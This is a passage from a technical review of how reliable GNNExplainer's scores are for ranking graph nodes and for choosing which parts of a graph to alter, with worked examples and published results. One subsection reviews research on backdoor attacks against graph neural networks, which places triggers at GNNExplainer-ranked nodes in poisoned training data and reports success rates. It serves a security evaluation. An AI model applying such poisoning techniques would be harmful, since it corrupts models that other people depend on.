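| B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 3 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 3 |
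| D | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2 |

Averaging selects A and D. Counting selects B and C, and so does the median. The two shortlists have no node in common.

A and D each matter a lot in two graphs and little in the rest. This could happen if the patients had two forms of a disease, in which case a separate shortlist for each group would be more useful than either combined list. B and C reach the top two by margins of only 0.05 to 0.08, and two nodes with no influence typically end up about 0.03 apart by chance. Counting top-two appearances therefore gives small, partly random margins the same weight as large ones.

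Counts also need to be compared with chance. A node ranked at random would have a 50% chance of being in the top two of four in each graph, and so a 50% chance of being there in at least three of the five graphs. The counts for B and C are therefore no evidence that these nodes matter.

Averaging is less reliable when graphs differ in size, because the same contribution can score high in a large graph and low in a small one, as shown earlier. Ranking the scores within each graph reduces this effect.

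*XGDAG* (Mastropietro, De Carlo and Anagnostopoulos, 2023) explains the prediction for every gene already linked to a disease. It then ranks other genes by the number of explanations they appear in, and breaks ties by their total score in those explanations. Applied to the table with a top-two cutoff, this rule gives the order B, C, A, D.

*GNN-SubNet* (Pfeifer, Secic and colleagues, 2022) represents each patient by the same protein network, with that patient's gene expression and DNA methylation as node features. It learns a single mask for the whole dataset, with one weight per protein. At each step, it sums the loss over a sample of patients, which it redraws every 50 steps. It then turns the protein weights into edge weights and searches for tightly connected groups of proteins. The highest-ranked group is the candidate disease subnetwork.

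A shared mask can hide differences between patients. If a protein supports the prediction in half the patients and counts against it equally in the other half, the effects cancel, and the penalties push its weight down as if it had no influence.

### Disease genes

*Modified GNN-SubNet* (Milchi, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used data from kidney cancer patients to compare GNN-SubNet's shared mask with the mean and the median of separate masks for each patient. Pfeifer and colleagues had reported a top subnetwork of eight genes, including HOXB13 and MEIS1. This subnetwork never ranked first in ten repeats with the shared mask, and it ranked first once in ten repeats with the mean and once with the median. Each repeat seems to have included training a new network, so the explanation's random seed is only one possible cause of the different results.

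| Method | Fidelity | Sparsity | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mask | 0.856 | 0.043 | 75.0% |
| Mean of separate masks | 0.861 | 0.019 | 75.8% |
| Median of separate masks | 0.837 | 0.039 | 73.0% |

Fidelity here is RDT-fidelity, the share of predictions that stay the same after random changes to low-weight features. The differences in fidelity are small and follow the accuracy of the networks, so they don't show that one way of combining masks is better. Sparsity is 0 when all proteins have equal weight. All three sparsity values are close to 0, so the masks barely distinguish between proteins. Averaging gives the most even weights, as one would expect if much of the variation between proteins is noise that cancels out.

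According to GNN-SubNet's *Complete Documentation*, its main explanation function performs one run by default, so users who keep the default cannot see the variation between runs.

Mastropietro and colleagues tested XGDAG on ten diseases in a network of 19,761 genes. They trained on a curated set of gene–disease links and counted how many further links from a larger database each method recovered. The XGDAG versions that used GNNExplainer or GraphSVX, a method based on Shapley values, did best on long lists. On short lists, which matter more to a reviewer, DIAMOnD was sometimes better. DIAMOnD looks for genes with unusually many connections to known disease genes and doesn't need a GNN. XGDAG became competitive on short lists too when trained on a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

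Much of XGDAG's success comes from a step that doesn't use explanations. Before training, it labels genes by how likely they are to be linked to the disease, and it keeps only the likely ones in the ranking. GNNExplainer without this step did clearly worse.

GNNExplainer did worst of the methods that Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) tested on breast cancer data in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*. They trained a graph neural network on gene expression from 1,222 samples and used each method to rank all the genes in a protein network. The table shows the percentage of genes that each method ranked below three well-known cancer genes.

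| Gene | GNNExplainer | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 21.6 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| BRCA1 | 18.6 | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| ESR1 | 29.7 | 73.6 | 99.8 |

The comparison favours Integrated Gradients because of the formula Higgins and colleagues used to rank the genes. It rewards high scores one or two steps away and low scores further out, and they designed it after seeing this pattern in the results of Integrated Gradients. GNNExplainer's scores rose with distance. But GNNExplainer also did badly on a measure that doesn't use this formula. Its average score near the cancer genes was less than 0.3 times its average elsewhere.

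The other methods' success may be partly due to degree, the number of connections a gene has. All three genes are hubs, so counting connections would also favour them, and the ranking from Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.72 with degree. When Higgins and colleagues removed the effect of degree, BRCA1 fell from rank 900 to rank 2,037 under Integrated Gradients.

One of their findings may reflect the data rather than biology. Integrated Gradients scored the cancer genes themselves exactly 0, and GNNExplainer did the same for BRCA1, while Saliency gave TP53 0.035. A missing or zero input value for these genes would produce this pattern, because Integrated Gradients and PyG's node mask score a zero feature as 0, but Saliency does not.

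GNNExplainer was better at finding one relevant node than at separating all the relevant nodes from the rest. In artificial graphs of 12 nodes with a five-node pathway, its top node was always on the pathway, but only 50% of its total score fell there, compared with 72% for Integrated Gradients. Part of the gap arises because GNNExplainer gives even irrelevant nodes scores well above zero. If it scored all five pathway nodes at 0.73 and the seven others at 0.28, the separation would be perfect, but only 65% of the score would fall on the pathway.

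A biologist who wants to inspect a whole gene module has to choose its size. *CGMega*, which uses GNNExplainer to find modules around cancer genes, limits each module to 20 edges within two steps of the cancer gene. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* calls such thresholds arbitrary. It adds that GNNExplainer's objective does not account for biological plausibility, so a highly ranked edge may make no mechanistic sense.

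### Scores as reasons for a decision

Some organisations have to tell people why a model decided against them. Golgoon, Franks and colleagues at Discover Financial Services note in *MbExplainer* (2024) that lenders need reason codes for adverse credit decisions even when a model uses a GNN's output. Nerini and colleagues' software turns scores into sentences for such explanations, with the EU AI Act's transparency rules in mind. Their example explains a loan refusal by citing a high debt-to-income ratio with an "importance" of 0.73, an acceptable credit history, and links to three accounts with past defaults. They did not include this feature in their benchmark.

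GNNExplainer's scores can't support such a letter on their own. A weight of 0.73 on the debt ratio doesn't measure how much it mattered, and a low score on the credit history can't show that it counted in the applicant's favour.

The reasons may also change if the lender runs GNNExplainer again with a different random seed. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained networks that told different kinds of random graph apart with perfect accuracy, but GNNExplainer's feature importances still varied substantially with the seed. An applicant who appeals could therefore receive a different main reason for the same decision by the same model, and fixing the seed would only hide the problem.

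Even if GNNExplainer reports the same reason on every run, that reason can mislead an applicant. Suppose that a high debt ratio and a link to a defaulted account are each enough for a refusal. GNNExplainer may report only one of them, as in the earlier network where either of two edges was enough. If it reports only the debt ratio, an applicant who pays off the debt would be refused again because of the link, which the first letter didn't mention. Before stating a reason, a lender can remove it from the input and check that the decision changes. If it doesn't, the letter should include the other reason too.

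Many lenders also feed the GNN's output into a second model, often one built from decision trees. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so GNNExplainer can't learn masks through them. If it is applied to the GNN alone, it explains an intermediate result instead of the credit decision. Golgoon and colleagues developed MbExplainer to explain the two models together.

### What counts as confirmation

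Independent evidence about a node can confirm that it was worth inspecting. A second run of GNNExplainer uses the same network, data and objective, so it repeats any mistake that comes from them.

| Check | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| GNNExplainer with a new seed | an effect of the starting values |
| another explanation method, same network | a quirk of GNNExplainer |
| a new network, same data | a quirk of the first network |
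| the same analysis on new data | a quirk of the first dataset |
| outside evidence about the node | a node that is irrelevant in the world |

A repeatable explanation doesn't indicate that the prediction is correct. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) reports a test of this on card transactions, using explanations of an LSTM, a neural network for sequences.

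In that 2026 test, explanations were more repeatable for flagged transactions, whether or not they were fraudulent. Among fraudulent transactions, repeatability separated those the model caught from those it missed with an AUC of 0.59. Among legitimate transactions, the AUC for separating correct from incorrect decisions was 0.36 to 0.39, so wrongly flagged transactions tended to have more repeatable explanations.

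In fraud review, outside evidence can be a cardholder's complaint that arrives after the prediction. In malware analysis, it can be what the highlighted code does when an analyst runs it. In biology, it can be the effect of switching off a gene in cells. XGDAG's test against links missing from its training data comes close to outside evidence, although the two databases share some sources.

A literature search is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers have studied so many proteins in connection with cancer that a search may find links for almost any group. Milchi found published links to cancer for subnetworks from all three methods, even though the subnetworks differed from run to run. A fair test is to run the same search on random genes with similar numbers of connections. Higgins and colleagues call for such controls, along with independent biological validation, before anyone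 draws conclusions about mechanisms.

An organisation can test the ranking by mixing nodes chosen by GNNExplainer's scores with nodes chosen by degree, then having reviewers judge each node's relevance without knowing how it was chosen. If 40% of one list and 30% of the other prove relevant, reviewers must check about 350 nodes from each list for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nerini and colleagues recommend at least 200 cases before using an explanation method in production, and the eBay comparison had 41.

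## Using the scores to choose what to alter

People also use GNNExplainer's scores to decide which parts of a graph to change. An engineer may delete low-scored edges to make a network run faster, and a chemist may replace a low-scored group of atoms. This requires more of the scores than inspection does, where a reviewer who opens an irrelevant account loses a few minutes and sees the mistake. Someone who deletes a node is relying on its score to predict how the network will respond without it, but GNNExplainer never runs the network with only that node removed.

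How useful GNNExplainer's scores are for choosing what to alter depends on the aim. Its objective suits alterations meant to leave a prediction unchanged, because if the high-scored part of a graph is sufficient for the prediction, the rest should be removable without affecting it. To change a prediction, the user needs to know how far an alteration will move the probability, which the scores don't measure.

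PyG's node mask scales a node's features but keeps its edges, so the node's weight is a poor guide to how the prediction changes when the node and its edges are removed.

### Deleting edges to save computation

A GNN computes a message for every edge, so it runs faster on a graph with fewer of them. Graph sparsification means deleting the edges that the predictions can do without. Akkas and Azad used explanation scores to choose these edges:

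1. Explain the trained network's prediction for every node.
2. Average each edge's scores over all the nodes whose predictions it can affect.
3. Delete the edges with the lowest averages until the graph reaches the target size.
4. Run the same trained network on the smaller graph and measure its accuracy.

Adding up the scores instead of averaging them made no significant difference. The network needs no retraining, and the same scores can be used for every target size.

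GNNShap, Akkas and Azad's own method for estimating a Shapley value for each edge, gave the best results. The last column gives the number of operations (one multiplication and one addition each) that the network needs to pass messages.

| Dataset and network | Edges deleted | Loss of accuracy | Fall in message-passing operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 80% | under 2% | 64% (305,000 to 110,000) |
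| PubMed, GCN | 80% | under 2% | 65% (2,058,000 to 711,000) |
| PubMed, GAT | 80% | none | 65% |
| Coauthor-CS, GAT | 55% | none | 49% |

Deleting 80% of the edges cuts operations by less than 80% because each node also sends a message to itself, and sparsification does not remove those messages. Cora has 10,556 directed edges and 2,708 nodes, which makes 13,264 messages per round. After the deletion, 4,819 messages remain, or 36%.

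The saving on a whole prediction can be much smaller, because the GCN also multiplies each paper's 1,433 features by a table of weights with 16 columns. For all of Cora, that takes about 62 million operations if the software doesn't skip the zeros in the features, compared with 305,000 for the messages.

Akkas and Azad compared GNNShap with seven other explanation methods, including GNNExplainer. They found no significant differences among the seven, though PGExplainer tended to do worst. They attribute part of GNNShap's lead to its negative scores, which mark edges that count against a prediction. When they replaced GNNShap's scores with absolute values, accuracy on the smaller graphs fell significantly.

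That experiment reproduces the fault of methods such as Saliency, which rank a strongly harmful edge near the top and so keep it. GNNExplainer has a milder version of this problem. Suppose four edges have the scores below and two of them must be removed.

| Edge | Shapley value | Absolute value | GNNExplainer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongly useful | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| useful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
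| useless | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| harmful | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

Ranking by Shapley value and ranking by GNNExplainer's scores both delete the useless and harmful edges. Ranking by absolute value keeps the harmful edge and deletes a useful one. If only one edge has to go, chance determines whether GNNExplainer deletes the useless edge or the harmful one. The missing sign therefore makes little difference to GNNExplainer when an engineer deletes most of a graph. Akkas and Azad's other explanation, that GNNShap separates important edges from unimportant ones more cleanly, better fits GNNShap's lead at high deletion rates.

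A negative score means that an edge counts against the label the network predicted, which may be wrong. The GCN in this experiment classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly. For the papers it misclassified, the edges with negative scores may support the correct label, and deleting them makes the network more confident in the wrong one.

Shin and Shin (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fidelity⁻ for Graph Pruning*, tested a similar procedure, with random edge deletion as a control. At each of 20 deletion levels, from 5% to 100% of the edges, they ranked seven explanation methods and random deletion by the accuracy of a GAT, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The ranks below are averages over the 20 levels, with edge scores averaged over nodes.

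| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Random deletion | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 5.11 | 7.53 | 1.53 |
| Cora | 7.42 | 6.42 | 1.95 |
| CiteSeer | 7.68 | 5.47 | 1.74 |
| PubMed | 7.26 | 3.05 | 2.21 |

Deleting edges at random worked better than following GNNExplainer's scores on all three citation networks. Summing the scores gave the same result there and also put GNNExplainer behind random deletion on BA-Shapes (7.42 against 6.47). Ranks don't show how large the gaps in accuracy were.

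If the scores were pure noise, GNNExplainer would perform about as well as random deletion, so something systematic must have made it perform worse. The way the scores are combined across nodes is a plausible cause, and Shin and Shin call for a more sophisticated method. Suppose one edge is essential to one node and irrelevant to 50 others, with a weight of 0.73 for the first and 0.27 for the rest. Averaging gives the edge a score of 0.28, so it is among the first deleted, although deleting it changes a prediction. Summing gives it 14.2, which is more than the 13.9 of an edge that is essential to all 19 nodes that use it.

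GNNExplainer had the best fidelity of the seven methods on Cora, meaning that the network's output changed least when Shin and Shin deleted the half of the edges with the lowest scores. The reported change was 0.0000002, about the size of 32-bit rounding error. That is implausibly small for a graph that has lost half its edges, so the accuracy ranks should carry more weight.

Scoring every edge also takes one explanation per node. At the 0.87 seconds per explanation that Nerini and colleagues measured, Cora's 2,708 nodes would take 39 minutes and PubMed's 19,717 nodes nearly five hours. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* calls such repeated runs computationally prohibitive on pharmaceutical knowledge graphs. Scoring every edge is worthwhile only if the graph stays the same and the network runs on it many times.

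### Making extra training graphs

When labelled graphs are scarce, researchers often use data augmentation, which means altering the graphs they have and keeping the labels. A random alteration can destroy the pattern that determines the label. To avoid this, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations*, kept each graph's explanation intact and removed a small number of edges elsewhere.

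The networks were trained on 50 labelled graphs per dataset. The table compares test accuracy after augmentation guided by GNNExplainer with that of the best alternative on each dataset. The alternatives were training without augmentation and five standard augmentations that ignore explanations, such as deleting random edges or nodes.

| Dataset | GCN: best rival | GCN: GNNExplainer | GIN: best rival | GIN: GNNExplainer |
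|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 85.6% | 87.2% | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Benzene | 75.3% | 76.2% | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 62.1% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 76.3% |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 94.4% | 96.3% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| D&D (proteins) | 65.2% | 66.1% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Proteins | 70.0% | 70.4% | 66.5% | 68.5% |

Guided augmentation gave higher accuracy than the competing method in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 1.7 percentage points for the GCN and 3.7 for the graph isomorphism network (GIN). Zheng and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 2.40% and 5.04%. The gains on the two protein datasets are smaller than the variation between runs.

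This is the best evidence that GNNExplainer's scores can guide an alteration, but the scores may not account for all of the gains. PGExplainer did about equally well. The largest gains were on Fluoride-Carbonyl, where GNNExplainer's edge scores had an AUC of only 0.64 in the test across ten networks. Because those explanations were so rough, the gains may have had another cause, such as the mildness of the alterations. A better control would protect a random part of each graph, the same size as the explanation, and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

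Protecting the explanation doesn't help if the altered graphs look unlike real ones. In an extreme example from Zheng and colleagues, every graph in one class has 20 edges and contains a cycle, every graph in the other has 21 edges and contains a star, and the classifier can only count edges. One graph from each class is enough for it to learn the difference. But deleting an edge outside the star from a 21-edge graph leaves a 20-edge graph still labeled "star", so the classifier can no longer separate the classes by counting.

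The same problem appeared in their experiments, this time with the known correct explanations protected. Mild alterations helped consistently. On BA-2motifs, GIN passed 90% accuracy with four training graphs, compared with about 75% without augmentation. Drastic alterations, such as removing 30% of the unprotected bonds in Benzene molecules, mostly failed to help, and they made the GCN perform worse on Benzene.

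Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation-Preserving Augmentation for Semi-Supervised Graph Representation Learning*, applied the idea to networks that learn mainly from unlabelled graphs, using a trained explainer instead of GNNExplainer. With one of their two learning methods, protecting the explanation raised accuracy in 25 of 30 comparisons. Only one gain exceeded the variation between runs, a rise from 80.3% to 86.0% on MUTAG when the alteration was dropping nodes.

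### Editing molecules

Medicinal chemists improve a drug candidate by changing one part of the molecule at a time while trying to keep the parts that make it work. In *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026) suggest using explanation scores to choose which parts to change. They divide each molecule into fragments that chemists can synthesise, and each fragment becomes one node of the graph. The chemist would keep the highest-scored fragment and consider replacing low-scored ones. In their worked example, an inhibitor of the enzyme BACE, the fragment that recognises the enzyme ranks highest and two groups at the edge of the molecule rank lowest.

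Lopes Almeida and Pöhner did not test any replacement. They scored the same fragments with GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients, and the two methods often ranked them differently. They measured the agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across nine combinations of dataset and approach, the median correlation was 0.33 and the range was −0.03 to 0.84. They therefore warn that the ranking for an individual molecule depends on the explainer.

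Even an accurate score for the present fragment can't fully predict the effect of a swap, which also depends on the new fragment. *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026) tested how well atom scores account for swaps, using pairs of molecules that share a core and differ in one group. If the scores locate the effect correctly, the swapped group's total score should change and the core's should stay the same. If, for example, a swap changes the group's total by 0.6 and the core's by 0.4, the share that leaks into the core is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 40%.

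For nearly every property, explanation methods struggled to avoid attributing the change to the core. The exception was logD, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. It is almost a sum of contributions from individual atoms, whereas other properties, such as how well a drug passes through cells, depend on interactions between groups. The test did not include GNNExplainer, and its weights have no unit, so a chemist could not compare them with a measured change in logD anyway.

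Chemists can avoid the problem by treating the score as a suggestion and running the network on the edited molecule. The software in *MolExplain* (2026) supports this by colouring the parts of the molecule behind a prediction, letting the chemist edit the drawing, and running the network again. The change in the prediction shows the effect of the actual edit, so a bad suggestion wastes only one edit.

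*Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* describes substructure mask explanation, which masks one whole chemical group at a time and records how the prediction changes, instead of using GNNExplainer's learned weights. The result shows whether the group raises or lowers the prediction, and by how much. Chemists have used the method to help optimise molecules for properties such as solubility.

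### Tampered training data as a test of the ranking

The most direct test of whether GNNExplainer's node ranking helps in choosing what to alter comes from security research. In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters part of a network's training data so that the network later gives a chosen label to any graph containing a planted pattern. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Xue and Picek, 2021) compares placing the pattern at the nodes GNNExplainer scored highest, at the nodes it scored lowest, and at random nodes. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on test graphs whose true label was not the attacker's chosen label.

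| Dataset and network | Highest-scored nodes | Lowest-scored nodes | Random nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 93.66% | 97.69% | 98.24% |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 73.55% | 82.24% | 79.73% |
| Facebook activity, GIN | 95.35% | 100% | 100% |
| Facebook activity, GraphSAGE | 67.22% | 69.57% | 64.23% |

These rates are based on about 800 of the Mutagenicity test graphs. With GIN, the attack therefore failed on about 51 graphs when the pattern was on the highest-scored nodes, 18 when it was on the lowest-scored nodes and 14 when it was on random ones. The difference between 51 and 14 is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test graphs, but the difference between 18 and 14 could easily be. Confirming a gap that small would take roughly 10,000 test graphs per position.

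With GraphSAGE on Mutagenicity, the highest-scored nodes again did clearly worse than random ones. The lowest-scored nodes did better than random ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The Facebook results come from only about 166 graphs. They show the same order for GIN and no reliable differences for GraphSAGE. Separately trained networks also differ from one another, which adds uncertainty that these counts don't include.

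The top of the ranking was therefore informative in three of the four settings. Xu, Xue and Picek suggest that overwriting the most important nodes removes what distinguishes the classes, so the network has to use more of its capacity to tell them apart. Choosing the lowest-ranked nodes did not visibly beat choosing at random in any setting.

One possible reason is that nodes with little influence end up in a largely arbitrary order, as shown earlier. Another is that random nodes are mostly unimportant too. The pattern covered about six of the 30 nodes in an average Mutagenicity molecule. If six nodes matter, a random choice of six includes only 1.2 of them on average, so even a perfect ranking could improve only a little on random choice.

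Xu, Xue and Picek also argue that a pattern on low-scored nodes is harder to detect. They measured the attack's success and the loss of accuracy on untampered graphs but ran no detection method, so the claim is untested.

In *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) repeated the comparison on citation networks. They used GNNExplainer to rank the features of individual papers instead of the nodes of a graph, and they ran each experiment ten times.

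| Dataset and network | Highest-scored features | Lowest-scored features |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.08% | 98.65% |
| Cora, GAT | 97.91% | 99.89% |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 97.70% | 98.96% |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 98.54% | 99.88% |

The lowest-scored positions did better every time, by 8.6 points in one case and by one or two points in the others. The experiment had no random control, so we can't tell whether choosing the lowest-scored positions is better than choosing at random. The features are words, and if absent words score 0, as they do in PyG, the lowest-scored features are nearly all absent words in an arbitrary order. The comparison is then largely between words that a paper contains and words that it doesn't, which can be told apart without an explanation method.

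### Deleting nodes directly

In a small graph, there is little need to forecast the effect of a deletion, because running the network on the altered graph measures it. For a graph with 30 nodes, the costs are:

| Procedure | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| delete each node in turn | 30 runs | effect of each node, with its sign and size |
| delete each pair of nodes | 435 runs | joint effect of every pair |
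| delete each set of three nodes | 4,060 runs | joint effect of every three |
| GNNExplainer, one seed | 100 training steps | one ranking |
| GNNExplainer, average of ten seeds | 1,000 training steps | a steadier ranking |

A training step typically takes two to three times as much computation as a run of the network, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to get the gradients. The steps also have to follow one another, while a computer can process all 30 altered graphs in one batch. Trying every node and every pair of nodes takes 465 runs of the network, which is much less computation than running GNNExplainer ten times.

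Suppose the network predicts "yes" for a 30-node graph, and someone wants to reverse the prediction by deleting as few nodes as possible. Only four nodes matter. Either v or w is enough to provide the main evidence, u adds a little more, and h counts against the prediction:

p = sigmoid(4 × max(m_v, m_w) + m_u − m_h − 2)

With PyG's default settings, GNNExplainer gives a weight of about 0.7 to u and to whichever of v and w starts with the higher weight, say v. Node h ends near 0.27. Node w scores exactly 0 because v hides its effect from the first step. The other 26 nodes also score exactly 0.

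| Nodes deleted | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.88 |
| u | 0.73 |
| v alone or w alone | 0.88 |
| h | 0.95 |
| GNNExplainer's top two (u and v) | 0.73 |
| GNNExplainer's top three (u, v and h) | 0.88 |
| v and w | 0.12 |

Deleting the three nodes that GNNExplainer scores highest leaves the predicted probability unchanged. Deleting each of the 30 nodes separately shows that u supports the prediction and h opposes it, which can't be determined from the scores. Single deletions don't identify v and w, but deleting each of the 435 possible pairs does. Running GNNExplainer again after deleting v would also identify w, because w's score would then rise to about 0.7.

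Deleting parts of a graph and rerunning the model is feasible in many of the settings where people use GNNExplainer. In the node-classification experiments of Ying and colleagues, deleting each node of a computation graph in turn would have taken fewer model runs than GNNExplainer took steps. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner cut BACE molecules into about seven fragments each. Seven fragments have 128 subsets, so a chemist could run the model on every combination with less computation than one explanation takes.

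Like any removal test, direct deletion can produce graphs unlike those the network was trained on, and it shows only how the prediction changes when something is removed. Someone who plans to replace a group of atoms or correct an account's records should instead run the network on the graph with that change. The result is still a prediction, so a laboratory test is needed to find out whether the new molecule dissolves better.

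### Large graphs and joint effects

The number of single deletions grows in proportion to the graph's size, but the number of combinations grows much faster. A neighbourhood with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs of nodes. GNNExplainer still takes 100 steps, although each step takes longer on a larger graph.

Scores can then narrow the search. A user could average GNNExplainer's scores over ten seeds, take the 20 highest-scored nodes, and test each one and every pair, which takes 210 runs. The shortlist would leave out nodes like w, whose effect another node hides. Repeating the procedure after each deletion recovers some of them.

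Gradient methods are a better filter for the effects of single deletions on large graphs. Input×Gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass, and in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark it ranked edges by the effect of removing them better than GNNExplainer did. Integrated Gradients can also detect some substitutes that single deletions miss, because it measures gradients at reduced input strength.

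The case for using GNNExplainer is strongest when the aim is to keep a small set of nodes and alter everything else. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 nodes out of 100, too many to test, and GNNExplainer's objective rewards finding a small set that preserves the prediction. Running the network once more on the chosen set shows whether those nodes are enough to preserve it. The results on data augmentation fit this pattern, but sparsification adds the problem of combining thousands of separate explanations.

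### Controls for alteration

Before relying on the scores, users can compare them with three simpler ways of choosing what to alter.

The minimum control is to alter the same number of randomly chosen nodes or edges, with several repeats because a single random set can do well by chance. Without this control, the tampering results on Mutagenicity would have made choosing the lowest-ranked nodes seem effective, when random nodes did just as well.

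One control is to alter the best-connected nodes, which tests whether the scores add any information beyond degree, the number of edges a node has. Deleting a node with ten edges disrupts a graph more than deleting a node with one, whatever the network has learned. A ranking that favours well-connected nodes, as summing edge weights does, can look accurate for that reason alone. None of the tampering experiments included this control. When deletions are meant to leave the prediction unchanged, the matching control is to delete the least-connected nodes.

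Deleting nodes directly measures the effect that the scores are supposed to predict. If a graph is too large to test every node, a user can delete 100 randomly chosen nodes one at a time, record how much each deletion changes the predicted probability, and calculate the rank correlation between these changes and the scores. This takes 100 runs of the network. A correlation near 0 means that the scores don't predict the effect of deleting single nodes in that graph, though they could still reflect the joint effects of several nodes.
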